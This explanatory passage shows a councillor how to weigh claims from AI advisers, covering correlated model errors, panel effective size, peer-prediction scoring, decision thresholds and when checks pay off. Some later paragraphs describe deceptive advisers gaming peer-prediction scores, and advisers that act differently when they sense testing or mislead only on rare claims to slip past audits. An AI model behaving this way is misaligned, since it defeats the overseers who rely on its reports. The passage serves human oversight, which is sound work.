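Suppose two advisers are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and random, the second would agree with the first 80% of the time when the first was right and about 7% of the time when it was wrong. Agreement would be 12 times as likely when the first was right (a likelihood ratio of 12), so it should raise the councillor's confidence from 80% to 98%. Suppose instead that the second adviser is wrong on 60% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, so it repeats the first adviser's error 36% of the time. To be right on 80% of questions overall, it must also be right on 90% of those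 that the first gets right. The likelihood ratio falls to 90 ÷ 36 = 2.5, and agreement raises her confidence only to 91%.

Better models may not solve this problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) examined 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for accurate models agreeing more often. They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

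A newer benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), shows the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always pick it.

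On some questions, every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%) and on the same 12.7% of graduate science questions that they had to answer in their own words. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those questions right.

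Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent opinions a panel is worth. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 independent judges. By this formula, even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

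The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. These figures imply that the panel was right only about 63% of the time when its members disagreed. Kohli stresses that 90.9% is far below the near-certainty that agreement among nine independent judges would give, but the gap between 91% and 63% still gives a lay overseer a reason to check an answer when models disagree. The exact figures may not apply to factual claims, because the correct answers in this test were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed.

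It helps less than expected to choose models from different companies. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁ × p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

With one method of reading models' internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, that difference reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Replacing the second model with one that accepts only 10% of false claims would reduce that share to 6.3%, even with the correlation still at 0.36. In the actual tests, pairs from different families shared slightly fewer errors with one method and slightly more with another. *Inferred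 Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found a similarly small benefit from deliberately choosing dissimilar models, which reduced wrong majority answers from 15.4 to 14.4 per 100 questions.

Averaging doesn't remove shared errors from numerical estimates either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models tend to err in the same direction on the same question, with a correlation between 0.60 and 0.69 on measures that limit the influence of outliers. If ten models rely on old prices for pipe-laying, their average cost estimate will be too low, however closely they agree. A contractor's quote would be better evidence than estimates from ten more models.

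### Scoring advisers against one another

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding honest answers when nobody knows the correct ones. It relies on the idea that an informative answer helps an observer predict what other informed people will say. Economists developed these methods for people, such as students who grade one another's essays.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models. A small model estimates how likely one adviser is to give a certain answer, then reads a second adviser's answer and estimates again. The second adviser's score is the natural logarithm of the new probability minus that of the old one. An answer that raises the probability from 10% to 40% scores ln 4, or 1.39, and one that lowers it from 10% to 5% scores −0.69. Under the theory's assumptions, an adviser can't expect to score higher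 by lying if all the others answer honestly.

The small model can score advisers without having the correct answer, which makes the method attractive for overseeing advisers more knowledgeable than their judges. Qiu and colleagues found that the method identified deceptive answers better when the advisers were much larger than the model that scored them. But the correlation between scores and accuracy varied by subject, from 0.80 for mathematics to 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge, where less accurate models tended to score higher. The councillor's questions about dates and legal limits are closer to general knowledge than to mathematics.

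Peer prediction can also fail when too many advisers give false answers. In one experiment with four advisers, the scores favoured deception when two or more were deceptive, though a different small model was less susceptible to this problem. Shared mistakes are a related danger because an answer that gives an outdated legal limit, for example, predicts well what other models with the same outdated information will say.

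A similar method is to ask a model whether two texts draw on the same source, instead of which is better. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, score the result by adding the share of genuine pairs the model recognises to the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, then subtracting 1. If it recognises 80% and rejects 70%, the score is 0.5. When they altered texts to mislead the evaluators, this method still separated faithful texts from problematic ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77, while ordinary AI judges fell to between 0.54 and 0.67. The method can help check whether a summary preserves a document's content, but it cannot show that the content is correct.

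A councillor who can check some claims directly probably doesn't need peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) points out that students can always agree by grading essays on something easy to see, such as length, without reading them properly. The paper compares two ways of using a few trusted grades from teaching assistants. One combines them with peer prediction. The other rewards students for matching the trusted grade when there is one and gives them a fixed reward otherwise. The second, simpler scheme gave students a stronger reason to be honest and needed fewer trusted grades.

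That result is about incentives, so it applies most directly to training models. But it also suggests that a few trusted checks can be more useful than a lot of agreement. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 AI agents graded one another. The agents' scores matched their accuracy well on two standard sets of questions, but the paper says that these scores do not replace human judgement or tests with known answers.

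### When to act and what to check

Once the councillor has a probability for a claim, she has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. That depends on what she would gain by acting if the claim is true and what she would lose if it is false, compared with not acting. If the probability is p, acting gains her p × gain − (1 − p) × loss on average. This is positive when

p > loss ÷ (loss + gain).

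For example, an engineer's visit to the high street costs £500 and would save £20,000 if the main is about to burst. She loses £500 if the warning is false and gains £19,500 if it is true, so a visit is worthwhile if the probability of a burst is above 2.5%. The adviser's warning was 15.5% likely to be true, so she should send the engineer.

The formula also shows which claims are worth checking. If she would act without a check, a perfect check saves her the loss when the claim is false, so it is worth (1 − p) × loss. If she would not act without a check, a perfect check lets her get the gain when the claim is true, so it is worth p × gain. Here are three illustrative decisions.

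| Claim | Action | Gain if true | Loss if false | Act if p is above | p | Most a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The high street main will burst this winter | Send an engineer | £19,500 | £500 | 2.5% | 15.5% | £420 |
| The Mill Lane pipe is failing | Replace it now | £90,000 | £30,000 | 25% | 67% | £9,900 |
| The School Road pipe is copper, not lead | Leave it in place | £10,000 | £190,000 | 95% | 90% | £9,000 |

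She should act on the two less probable claims and not on the most probable one. The loss for School Road includes a value that the council has to choose for the harm lead would do to children. Doubling the loss to £380,000 would raise the threshold only from 95% to 97%, so a rough figure may be good enough.

A check is worth doing only if its result could change what she does. Suppose she runs the consistency test on the School Road claim, and 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones pass that test. A pass would raise the probability that the claim is true from 90% to 93%, and a failure would lower it to 53%. Both are below the 95% she needs to leave the pipe in place, so she would replace it either way and the test isn't worth doing. Digging a small hole to look at the pipe would settle the question, and is worth doing if it costs less than £9,000.

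The same reasoning applies to the adviser's original answer. The 1938 date is easy to check, but checking it can wait if the council would make the same decision about pipes from 1948. The £4 million estimate is more important to check, because the council might not go ahead at £9 million and only half of the adviser's cost estimates passed the audit. The councillor should therefore get a contractor's quote before she visits the archive.

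### Claims she cannot check in time

Nobody can check the five-year forecast before the council votes, but the councillor can ask the adviser to forecast next month's lead readings at several sites and compare the forecasts with the results. A good record would be some evidence for the longer forecast, but an adviser can predict next month well by assuming that little will change. She could also ask the adviser to predict what happened in similar towns, but it may have learned those outcomes in training, which would make it look better at forecasting than it is.

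She may not need an exact probability. Suppose she can only narrow the forecast's probability to between 5% and 50%. Monthly water tests would cost £2,000 and bring £100,000 of benefit if the forecast is true, so the threshold for ordering them is 2%. Even her lowest estimate is above that, so she can order them at once. If the threshold for replacing every pipe is 40%, that decision depends on where in the range the true probability lies. The council could then replace the pipes in the worst streets first and use the water tests to decide about the rest, provided the delay would not expose people to dangerous levels of lead.

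Audits and consistency tests also assume that the adviser behaves the same way when it is being tested as it does in ordinary use. It may not, either because test questions differ from ordinary ones or because the model responds to signs that it is being tested. The councillor can reduce this problem by auditing answers from ordinary use. If she draws her sample after the adviser has answered, her original questions can't reveal which claims she will check. Consistency tests are easier to recognise, because people rarely ask the same question in three different ways.

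Random checks can still miss bad behaviour confined to rare but important questions. If an adviser misleads on only one claim in 200, an audit of 40 claims has about an 18% chance of including a misleading claim. When one claim could decide how the council spends £4 million, the councillor should pay for a direct check of that claim, even if the adviser has done well in every audit.
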